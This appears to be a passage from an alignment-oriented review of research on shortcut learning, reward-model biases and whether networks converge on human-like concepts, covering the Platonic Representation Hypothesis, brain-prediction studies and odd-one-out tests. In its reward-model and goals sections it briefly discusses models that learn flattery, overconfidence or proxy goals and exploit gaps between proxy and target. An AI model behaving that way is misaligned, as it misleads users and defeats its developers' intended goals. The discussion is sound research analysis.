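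A language model can also take a shortcut in its reasoning, such as treating correlation as causation. People who carry lighters get lung cancer more often because many of them smoke, but a model using this shortcut would wrongly conclude that confiscating lighters would prevent cancer. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, tested six models on 1,360 causal questions and found such errors in 12.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers and 3.7% of GPT-5.2's. These figures count only wrong answers, so they don't show how often a model used the same shortcut and happened to be right.

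GPT-5.2 made few errors, but it corrected only 24.5% of them when given feedback about the outcome alone, compared with 77.6% when given a critique of its causal reasoning. Chang and Geng also proved that a reward that depends only on whether two things occur together cannot distinguish a direct cause from a hidden common cause. They argue that rewarding correct answers can therefore reinforce bad reasoning. The proof applies when both explanations fit everything the reward measures, and they did not train a language model to test the argument. GPT-5.2's low error rate suggests that its training corrected most mistakes of this kind, at least on questions like these.

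### What reward models favour

A reward model is much like a classifier and can take shortcuts in the same way. The features described earlier in work by Chen, Bharadwaj, Lamparth and their colleagues are all highly available. Every answer has a length, a few words are enough to make an answer sound confident, and a model can detect agreement by comparing the answer with the opinion in the user's question. But to tell whether an answer is correct, the model may have to solve the problem itself.

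The difference between predictiveness and availability helps explain why reward models favour these features. Some of the preference comes from the ratings, since a reward model that ignored length would predict people's scores less well. But the preference models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested often disagreed with the human majority, so they apparently favoured these features more than people did. Better raters would improve the ratings but might not fix this excess, because a model can rely on an available feature more than accurate data justify.

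Developers can penalise a shortcut they know about, but another may replace it. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, for example, overconfidence took its place. BERT's apparent rule about passive sentences is a similar case. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, networks did learn the reliable features once the easy one was removed, but the researchers had built the data so that only reliable features were left. Ordinary ratings offer many other shortcuts, and all of them may be easier to learn than correctness.

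### Are narrow data to blame?

Much of the evidence supports the reply that the data were too small or too narrow, and that modern models have outgrown the problem. Repainting the images changed which cue a ResNet-50 used, and adding 8% more well-chosen sentences nearly eliminated the word-overlap rule. Burgert and colleagues' results with newer training methods also suggest that relying on local fragments is not built into a ResNet.

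The narrowness of the training data seems to matter more than its size. The word-overlap rule survived nearly 400,000 examples because so few contradicted it, and doubling the data in the same proportions would have left the rule right just as often. Marty and colleagues expect more varied training conditions to help, because a shortcut that fails in some of them loses part of its advantage. Recent vision-language models have far more training data than any of the early networks, but the data are still narrow in this sense if most of the photographs don't separate the flat picture from the layout.

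Shah and colleagues' second experiment is harder to explain with this reply, because networks used the easy feature even though 5% of the labels contradicted it. They may still have had too few examples. Using the easy feature cuts the uncertainty per label from 1 bit to about 0.1 bits, so on Marty and colleagues' description-length account, it might take up to ten times as many examples to make the harder features worth learning. The networks got more than 98% of the training examples right but only about 95% of new ones, which suggests that they had memorised many of the exceptions.

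The counter-reply is that post-training data are narrow in the same way. The ratings and rewards that shape an assistant's behaviour cover much less than pretraining text does, and in most of them honesty may coincide with confidence or agreement. These data may even be worse than the sentences McCoy and colleagues studied. Those sentences were mostly labelled correctly, whereas a rater's mistake can turn an example that should count against the shortcut into one that supports it. McCoy and colleagues' remedy is also harder to apply here, because developers would need to know which shortcut to look for and which answers are right.

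Current models begin post-training with much better concepts than BERT had, which should make the intended feature easier to use. In the RoBERTa study described earlier, more pretraining shifted a model from surface features to grammatical ones. But more pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will use the concepts it has. Dan examined two open Qwen models and could recover the true positions of the objects in a picture from the language model's internal activity about as well as from exact measurements of the picture. Yet in the maps the models drew, the ratio of depth to width was only about a quarter to a third of its true value.

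The reply seems right about the cause of most of these failures, but it offers limited reassurance about post-training. Developers can remove a shortcut by broadening the data when they know what the data lack. They are most likely to know this for features that are easy to measure, such as length, and least likely for honesty on questions that raters can't check.

### From classifiers to goals

A classifier's shortcut is a mistake about what belongs in a category, and a system could make such mistakes while having exactly the goal its developers wanted. A household robot that judges gaps by how they look in a flat picture might misplace the furniture even if it had the right goal. In Dan's results, the models answered almost perfectly once they had the coordinates, which is evidence of a fault in perception but little evidence about the models' aims.

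The link to goals is stronger when the shortcut is in a reward model, because developers use reward models to tune language models. A language model tuned with a reward model that favours flattery might acquire flattery as a goal, or it might learn habits that don't carry over to new situations. Testing the reward model can't show which of these happened. The agent that kept collecting keys is more direct evidence about goals, because its behaviour did carry over, but it was a toy system with no human concepts to draw on.

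The lessons from classifiers may still apply in part, because gradient descent also trains systems that pursue goals. A feature's availability should therefore affect whether a goal attaches to it, as it affects whether a classifier uses it. The consequences could be worse for a goal, because a classifier makes errors only on the inputs it receives, while a system that pursues a proxy can seek out or create cases where the proxy and the target differ.

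The shortcuts in these experiments also look more like crude proxies than alien ones. People can name and check texture, word overlap and answer length. But researchers mostly found these shortcuts by guessing a cue and building a test for it, so a network that relied on a pattern nobody had a word for could pass all of these tests.

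## Whether different networks converge on the same representations

Researchers can also compare networks with one another, without first having to guess what cue a network uses. If networks with different designs and training data represent the world in much the same way, that supports Wentworth's claim that different learners converge on the same summaries. If their representations differ, there is less reason to expect any of them to match those of people.

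*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, training tasks and kinds of data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and better networks recover more of the reality that produced them.

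### Three reasons to expect convergence

The first proposed cause of convergence is task generality. A network that only has to tell dogs from cars can do it in many ways, such as by detecting wheels. Fewer representations would also let it name breeds, judge distances and describe the scene, so the more tasks a network learns, the fewer representations will work. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, large networks are more likely to be able to reach it, while small ones end up with different approximations. The third is simplicity bias. A large network could store the same facts in countless overcomplicated ways, but a bias toward simple solutions rules out most of them.

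Simplicity bias could also make networks converge on inaccurate representations. Several early image classifiers relied on similar crude cues, so they resembled one another more than they resembled people.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Some networks learn by judging whether two things occurred close together, in time or in a text. With enough data, such a network ends up with

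$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

Here *f*(*a*) is the list of numbers that represents *a*, and the left side is large when the lists for *a* and *b* point in similar directions. The fraction is how many times more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance, and *c* is a constant. If pictures and sentences both record every event completely, these frequencies are the same in both, so a vision network and a language network must learn the same similarities. The researchers found some support for this when they arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs, and separately by how language models represent their names, and got roughly the same layout.

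The argument fails when one kind of data leaves something out. Huh and colleagues themselves note that language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The target of the convergence is also unclear. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across kinds of data, but objects that the events behind the data are not a representation, so no network's representation could converge to them.

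### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers compare two networks by checking whether inputs with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. A researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes this as "measuring the similarity of similarities". Researchers can't compare the representations number by number, because the fifth number in one network's representation has no relation to the fifth in the other's.

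Huh and colleagues mainly used a mutual nearest-neighbour score. They gave a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the matching captions. For each item they listed the *k* items that each model placed closest to it, then worked out what share of the two lists overlapped:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{k}$$

*A* and *B* are the two models' lists for item *i*, and *n* is the number of items. Suppose there are four animals and *k* is 2. The image model groups them by appearance, so it puts dogs near wolves and cats near lions. The language model groups them by how people write about them, so it puts the two pets together and the two wild animals together.

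| Animal | Image model's two nearest | Language model's two nearest | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | dog, cat | lion, cat | 0.5 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Cat | lion, dog | dog, wolf | 0.5 |
| Lion | cat, dog | wolf, cat | 0.5 |

The score is the average of the last column, 0.625.

The real test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with *k* set to 10. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, and the relationship was close to linear. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, so the models shared between one and two of their ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a major difference.

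### Finding the true zero

A score should be compared with what two unrelated networks would get by chance. In the animal example, each model picks two neighbours from three candidates, so the chance score is 2/3, and 0.625 is no evidence of agreement. In general, the chance score for *k* neighbours among *n* items is *k*/(*n* − 1). For the Wikipedia test that is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01, so 0.16 is low but well above chance.

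Some other measures have a much higher chance level. One of the most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among all the items and gives 1 for a perfect match. Maria Brbić, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, says in *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (EPFL, 2026) that CKA rates two random networks as similar even when they have never seen any data.

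Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace the false similarity to two sources. One is width, the number of values (*d*) a network uses to represent each item. When networks are compared on only a few items (*n*), many values line up by accident, and the accidents don't cancel out. The chance level of CKA and other "spectral" measures therefore grows roughly as *d*/*n*, then levels off as *d* becomes large because the score can't exceed 1. For random noise, CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), so two unrelated networks with 1,024 values each would score about 0.5 on 1,024 items. In the vision-language comparison, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8. Larger models are usually wider, so their scores can rise with size even if they have learned nothing more in common.

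The other source is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks of 12 and 32 layers give 384 pairs, while networks of 40 and 80 layers give 3,200. With more pairs to choose from, the best accidental match will usually be better.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by measuring the chance level directly:

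1. They shuffle the captions so that each one goes with the wrong picture, using the same shuffle at every layer.
2. They repeat the full search through the layers and record the best score.
3. After many shuffles, they set a threshold, τ, that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. They rescale the real score, *s*, so that the threshold becomes zero and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

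With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. Shuffling doesn't change the networks' width or depth, so the threshold already includes any effect these have on the score.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same Wikipedia data. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and CKA did not increase systematically with model size. The correlation for another global measure fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, although the distances to those neighbours did not match between models. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near which, but not on the overall layout.

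The main measurement in the 2024 paper still holds after this correction. Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap partly because CKA showed only a very weak trend, and they doubted that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, was important. The correction does more to weaken the idea that networks share a single model of reality. Neighbour overlap alone never established this, because two networks can give items the same neighbours and still differ in overall layout.

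### How detailed the agreement is

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the items into one network of links with the shortest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, then counts the links that two models' trees share. This score also generally rose with model size after calibration, and its correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

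The new measure is less global than it sounds, however. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local, and some of that correlation is built in. The results on distances are more informative. You and colleagues gave less credit for a shared link when the models disagreed about its length. At a setting where a 10% disagreement reduces the credit to about 39%, the average neighbour score fell to 39% of its original level and the average tree score to 35%. A stricter rule was bound to lower the scores, but it also weakened their tendency to rise with model size. As models improve, they agree more about which items are related, but their agreement about how closely those items are related grows much less.

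Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, and in a set that small, a picture of a car may have only a few other cars near it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million items. The score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but means the models shared fewer than one in a hundred of their ten nearest neighbours. In a set with more cars, a vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, kept much stronger agreement under the same test, so the larger set alone doesn't explain the fall.

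When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the larger sets, agreement stayed about the same. This suggests that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The difference might arise because captions leave out much of what is in a picture, but lengthening captions beyond 100 to 250 words did little to increase agreement. With newer language models, agreement with vision models no longer rose in line with scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, though it still rose partly in line with measures closer to text prediction.

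Coarse agreement might be enough for a goal about paperclips, which are easy to tell from most other things. It is less reassuring for honesty, where the difficult cases include true but misleading statements that differ only slightly from honest ones.

### Do networks agree because people made their data?

Networks could agree on broad categories because people made the data, even if the world doesn't favour those categories. People decide what to photograph and how to describe it, and the text and images on the internet cover many of the same subjects. Koepke and colleagues say the category-level agreement they found is what one would expect from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues add that models could also become more alike because developers build for the same hardware and often try to make systems that reason like people.

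Shared architecture is another possible explanation. Usama and Chang (*Convergence Without Understanding*, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that randomly initialised models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, against 0.612 for trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture rather than learning. But they used uncorrected CKA, and models of this size represent each problem with more than 800 values, so the width problem would produce a high score even for untrained models. The 0.864 is at least as much a reason to distrust uncorrected CKA as it is evidence for the effect of architecture.

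Another of the researchers' results is harder to explain by width. The models' average CKA was 0.875 before the layer at which the researchers could first detect whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after it, although each model's width was the same throughout. The models seem to encode a question in similar ways and then diverge as they produce an answer. If this holds more generally, similar representations of the input are weak evidence about goals, because goals affect what a system does with the input.

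Models of molecules and materials give a better test of whether the world itself causes convergence, because the behaviour of atoms doesn't depend on how people describe it. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some read a molecule as a string of characters and others as the positions of its atoms in space. These two kinds of model agreed with each other more than vision and language models do in the highest published figures. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately had representations more similar to the best model's. *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* (Imperial College London) reports that seven leading models of the forces between atoms organise atomic environments in very similar ways, despite differences in design and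 data.

Shared human categories can't easily explain these results, which are the best evidence here that the structure of the world leads networks to similar representations. Training data still mattered a lot. On familiar materials, models with different designs and the same training data had more similar representations than models with the same design and different data. One model predicted the energies of small molecules well even though its representation had little in common with those of the other good models, so accuracy did not require the shared representation.

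Almost all the models did badly on structures very unlike their training data, yet their representations held nearly identical information. They had all missed the features that mattered, and their representations now grouped by architecture. So when networks agree in unfamiliar situations, where a difference between human and alien concepts would matter most, they may all be missing the same features.

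*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that learn how a simulated environment changes after each action, in tasks such as steering through a maze and handling a rope. Each network received its input from a different vision model, which the researchers kept fixed. Training often made the networks' representations more alike, especially when the inputs came from vision transformers. The networks did not generally become more like their own vision models, so learning to predict the environment seems to have made them more like each other. A network that used a ResNet as its vision model remained different from the rest, and longer training did not steadily make the networks more similar.

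The researchers also joined the first three layers of one network to the last three of another, with small trained adapters to translate between them. Six such combinations succeeded in 72–90% of attempts at a simple maze. In a harder task, success rates ranged from zero to 64%, and the two worst combinations both began with layers from the network that was weakest on that task. All the networks had the same basic design after the vision model, so this experiment shows that networks can converge despite different inputs, but it doesn't test very different learners. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably across runs.

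Even if the agreement between networks comes from human data, it would mean that the networks had learned human categories. According to the convergent abstraction hypothesis, however, these categories might not survive later training.

### From shared neighbours to shared concepts

If two networks place the same items close together, a category based on broad resemblance should cover mostly the same items in both. Networks taught the category "vehicle" from a few examples, for instance, should classify most ordinary pictures similarly. This supports the view that networks share many everyday categories, and it makes a wholly alien way of dividing up the world less likely.

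Sharing neighbours doesn't show that two models have the same concept. In the animal example, the dog has the same neighbours in both models, although the first compares animals by appearance and the second by how people write about them. A goal to protect "dogs and whatever is most like them" would lead the first model to protect wolves and the second to protect cats.

Agreement between networks also doesn't establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies to neural networks a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a dog is present, but a horse in poor light sometimes triggers it too. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and never be mistaken. The correlations are the same either way. Two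 networks could likewise have matching states that respond to answers that are both honest and confident, and the match would not show whether either network was tracking honesty. Landau and Keren argue that a state's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it, so researchers have to study the state's causes and effects inside the network.

The existing comparisons also provide little evidence about the concepts that matter most for a safe goal. Nobody can photograph honesty or consent the way they can photograph a car, so matching pictures with captions is a poor test of them. Language models can represent these concepts, but they learn them from much the same human writing, so we would expect them to agree whether or not the concepts are natural. Because the tests on molecules avoid human categories altogether, they can't show whether a learner without human data would arrive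 at the concept of a lie.

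## Whether those representations match human brains and judgments

Networks can resemble one another and still differ from people. Early image classifiers did, relying on similar crude cues. Researchers therefore also compare networks with people directly. Some use a network's activity to predict brain activity, and others check whether networks and people treat the same things as similar.

### Predicting brain activity

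For a brain comparison, researchers show a person and a network the same pictures or sentences. They record the network's internal activity and the person's brain activity, often with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. No part of the network corresponds in advance to a particular voxel, so the researchers fit a linear map, which predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the network's values. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, chose the weights with a standard formula:

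$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W}\left(\lVert Y - XW\rVert^{2} + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^{2}\right)$$

*X* has a row of network values for each picture, *Y* has the brain's responses to the same pictures, and *W* has the weights. The first term is the prediction error. The second, scaled by λ, penalises large weights, which makes the map less likely to fit noise. The researchers fit the map on most of the pictures and use it to predict responses to the rest. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

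Raugel and colleagues trained eight versions of DINOv3, an image model that learns from unlabelled pictures, and compared them with scans of eight people who had each viewed 10,000 scenes. Training raised the average correlation across voxels from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Larger versions did slightly better. A version with 1.1 billion parameters scored 0.107, and one with 21 million scored 0.096.

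Raugel and colleagues also trained three copies of one network on 10 million pictures each. One copy saw everyday photographs, another satellite images and the third microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like during training, so part of the match doesn't depend on what people choose to photograph. The copy trained on everyday photographs matched best, even in the first visual area of the cortex. The researchers suggest this is because brains develop while looking at similar scenes. If so, experience of the same surroundings matters even without human labels.

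The networks' responses quickly came to match those of early visual areas but needed far more training to match those of higher areas, including the prefrontal cortex. However, all eight networks belonged to one family, and fMRI is too coarse to show how individual neurons encode a concept.

### Better classifiers, worse models of vision

Other studies have found that networks can become less like people as they get better at recognising objects. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used data from games in which players marked the parts of a picture that they thought would help a person or a network recognise it. Players tended to mark features such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each of 84 networks, on a scale where 100%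 is the agreement between groups of people.

The best match was only 38%, from the network DenseNet121. More accurate networks matched people less well. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, had a match of 22%, the same as a network that was limited to small image patches and only 63% accurate. Only half of the networks matched people better than a single average map, which mostly favoured the centre of the picture.

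In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found a similar trend in brain recordings. They fitted 135 networks to the activity of neurons in two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict this activity less well. The neurons responded strongly to faces, objects and the context around faces, while the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks often responded to the background.

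A later review of this work, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), puts the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Up to that point, more accurate networks also predicted the monkey neurons' responses better, and the best explained about half of the variation. After that, the trend reversed. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beat people at the recognition task, predicted the responses no better than a small network from 2019.

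These results don't directly contradict those of Raugel and colleagues, who varied size and training within one family of networks and measured human brains with fMRI. Linsley and colleagues compared many families by their accuracy on ImageNet and measured individual neurons in monkeys. A network can become more accurate by relying on shortcuts, such as background textures or watermarks, without becoming more like a brain. More training on everyday scenes may therefore make networks more brain-like, while more pressure to get the labels right may not.

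The mismatch can be fixed, at least partly. Fel and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for relying on different parts of a picture than people do. These networks agreed more with people and were more accurate. In the 2023 study, six networks trained with the same method predicted the monkey neurons' responses better than any of the others. So these kinds of network can learn more human-like features, but ordinary training didn't lead them to.

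### Language models and the brain

The evidence for language models looks more favourable at first. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which used linear maps like the one above. Larger and more capable models generally predicted brain activity better, and so did models that learned from pictures or sound as well as text. One group found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, brought an average improvement of 6%, while another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

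Many of the studies found that a model's middle layers matched the brain best, and that the final layers, which are closest to the output, matched it less well. Usama and Chang likewise found that language models resemble one another less as they produce an answer. A match with the brain is therefore only weak evidence about goals.

Some of these scores have a more basic problem. In one influential study, GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, appeared to account for all the explainable variation in one set of brain scans. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data, which came from people reading short passages. The original researchers had randomly assigned sentences to the sets used for fitting and testing. But scans taken close together in time resemble each other, and a sentence in the test set often had neighbours from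 the same passage in the fitting set.

To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contained no information about language, only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were. These features beat GPT2-XL in both of the experiments the team examined, and accounted for about 82% and 63% of what GPT2-XL had explained. Keeping each passage entirely in one set removes the problem. When the team did this, the length of a sentence, its position in the passage and the individual words in the sentence explained most of GPT2-XL's remaining score. Word senses in context and sentence structure added a little. An untrained copy of GPT2-XL explained nothing beyond length and position.

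The mistake doesn't affect the whole field. *Open reviews* (2025), commenting on a larger follow-up by the same group, attributes it to a particular thread of papers. But Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied stricter tests to three other collections of brain recordings and also found no convincing match. Jia required each model to beat a set of controls, such as an equal quantity of random numbers or the model's own activity shifted in time. The model beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but in none of these did it also beat the best control. The same approach detected similarities between repeated brain recordings in one of the collections, so it was capable of finding a match.

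Jia's test may be too strict, though. The best of several noisy controls will often score well by luck. Some controls, such as reversing the context or permuting the labels of the model's layers, may also preserve much of the model's information about the text, so failing to beat them doesn't show that the model lacked that information. Jia says the result is not a general verdict on language models and that some of the comparisons relied on few independent recordings.

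*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) reports that the correlations are specific to models trained on human language and persist when researchers use fewer values to represent each input. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) likewise attributes them to natural language, after comparing five models trained on simple stories with 20 trained on computer code. These results fit the view that human data shape what a model represents. They don't show that models and brains share concepts, because the correlations could reflect word frequency and sentence length, which models also learn from ordinary text.

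### Why a good fit can mislead

Even a correctly tested linear map can predict brain activity well when the network lacks the relevant concept. Suppose a brain region responds to animals, and a network has separate features for fur, eyes and grass but no category of animal. A weighted sum of the three would predict the region's response to most photographs, but the category would exist only in the weights the researchers fitted.

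Testing on held-out photographs wouldn't reveal this if those photographs also showed furry animals standing on grass. Revealing it would require unusual cases, such as a fish on a kitchen counter or a fur coat on a lawn. Similarly, a network's features for confidence, topic and sentence length could predict the activity of a brain region that responded to honest statements, as long as honesty and those features were correlated in the usual way in the test statements.

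The large number of weights makes this easier. GPT2-XL represents each sentence with 1,600 values, and the larger of the two reading experiments had only 384 sentences, so the map for a single voxel has about four times as many weights as sentences to fit. The penalty on large weights limits overfitting but still leaves many ways to combine the features.

*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* examined how well such maps identify the right model when researchers already know the answer. The researchers fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used each model in turn to generate artificial judgments and fitted all 20 models to them. The model that had generated the judgments did not always fit them best.

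A single score also doesn't show what produced it. *Back to the Feature* makes this criticism of work on language models, and proposes examining which model features contribute to the match. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes language models that researchers deliberately trained to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. These models did substantially worse on a collection of more than 200 language tasks. This suggests that the brain score reflects something useful for language, but not that the useful part is a set of human concepts.

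### Which one doesn't belong?

Judgments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can compare a network's answers with people's answers to the same question. In a common test, the person or network picks which of three objects is least like the other two. The third object changes which similarities matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes a large set of these judgments, gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, since both are food, but might not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

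In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared 4.7 million human odd-one-out judgments about 1,854 objects with 20 million choices derived from VGG-16, an older image classifier. For each set of three pictures, they found the two that the network represented most similarly and treated the third as its odd one out. They then looked for a small number of properties that would predict the choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network.

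Many of the network's properties made sense to people, but people relied on a different mix. Human choices depended mostly on what things are or what they are for, such as whether something was food or technology. The network relied much more on appearance, such as whether something was round, green or stringy, or on a blend of appearance and meaning. Four other image networks had a similar visual bias. The networks' choices could therefore match people's on many triplets but be based on different properties.

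Models that learn from language seem closer to people on this test. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments from language models, including some that also process images. The 66 properties that best predicted the models' choices were interpretable and grouped objects much as people do. They also corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, faces and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are "not identical to human ones" but share fundamental similarities with them.

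### Missing levels of human categories

People's categories form levels. A poodle is a dog, a dog is an animal, and an animal is a living thing. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) tested image models on three kinds of odd-one-out question, which used three broadly different things, three things from the same category, or two things from one category and one from another. A model choosing at random would be right a third of the time.

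| Type of question | Original models | After training on human-like judgments | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original models were good at finding category boundaries, which many of them had learned directly from labels. They did worst at judging how broad categories relate to one another. One model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. Two of Google's multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better image models, so adding language did not remove the gap.

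To correct this, Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one model to imitate a relatively small set of human judgments, used it to generate a much larger set of artificial ones, and trained the other models on those. The models then represented lizards as more similar to other animals, and on the broadest questions they matched the majority answer more often than people typically matched one another. The extra training also improved performance on other tasks. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests in which the models had only one labelled example of each category, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs chosen because networks misclassify them.

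This is good evidence that human category structure can help a network generalise, as we would expect if that structure reflected something real about the world. But it also counts against the idea that ordinary training will find the structure without help. Google DeepMind (2025) called the work a step towards more "intuitive and trustworthy" AI systems, but the tests measured how models classify pictures and did not examine whether a system with more human-like categories would have better goals.

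Language models have a related weakness within categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with results from classic psychology experiments covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. Grouping the items by how each model represented them produced groups that matched human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the average score in each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

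But the models were much worse at capturing how typical an item is. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. For most models, the correlation between human typicality ratings and the similarity of the item's representation to the category's was below 0.2. Shani and colleagues relate this to compression, which they measured with

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

*I*(*X*;*C*) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. Sorting 64 items into eight equal groups gives 3 bits, and sorting them into two equal groups gives 1. *D* is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its group, and β sets how much that distance counts. A low total means a few groups summarise the items well. The models' groupings always had a lower total than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress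 more aggressively, while people keep details that help them reason flexibly.

Part of that difference may come from the method. The researchers found the models' groups with k-means, which chooses groups to make *D* small, whereas nobody chose the human categories for that purpose. They also measured typicality from word representations, which might miss knowledge that a model would use if someone asked it about penguins. They needed access to the models' internals, so they could not test leading closed models. The agreement on broad categories and the weaker agreement on typicality are more convincing than the claim about compression.

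Researchers can also check a model's mistakes against human categories. *Abstraction Alignment*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study by Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), measures how much of a model's uncertainty can be accounted for by a map of how concepts in a field fit together. If a model splits its probability between oak and maple, it still gives a high probability to "tree". Splitting it between oak and lorry is a stranger mistake, although the model's accuracy might be the same in both cases. In tests with experts, the method distinguished errors that had seemed similar. It also sometimes led the experts to improve the human categories instead, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the model is wrong.

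### Moral and social concepts

Most of these judgments concern objects rather than concepts such as honesty or consent. Studies of emotional words come closer to such concepts. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,400 words. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed strongly with people on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, including emotion. They agreed less with people on how things feel, smell or taste and how people handle them.

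This is mildly encouraging, since moral concepts have more to do with emotion than with smell. It also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's expectation that AI and human concepts will overlap least where they depend on how the thinker's own mind works, as concepts of feelings presumably do. But a model can learn from text that people find funerals sad and still apply the concept of sadness differently than people would in an unfamiliar case. Carlsmith's schmonesty would also pass such a test, because it agrees with honesty in all ordinary cases.

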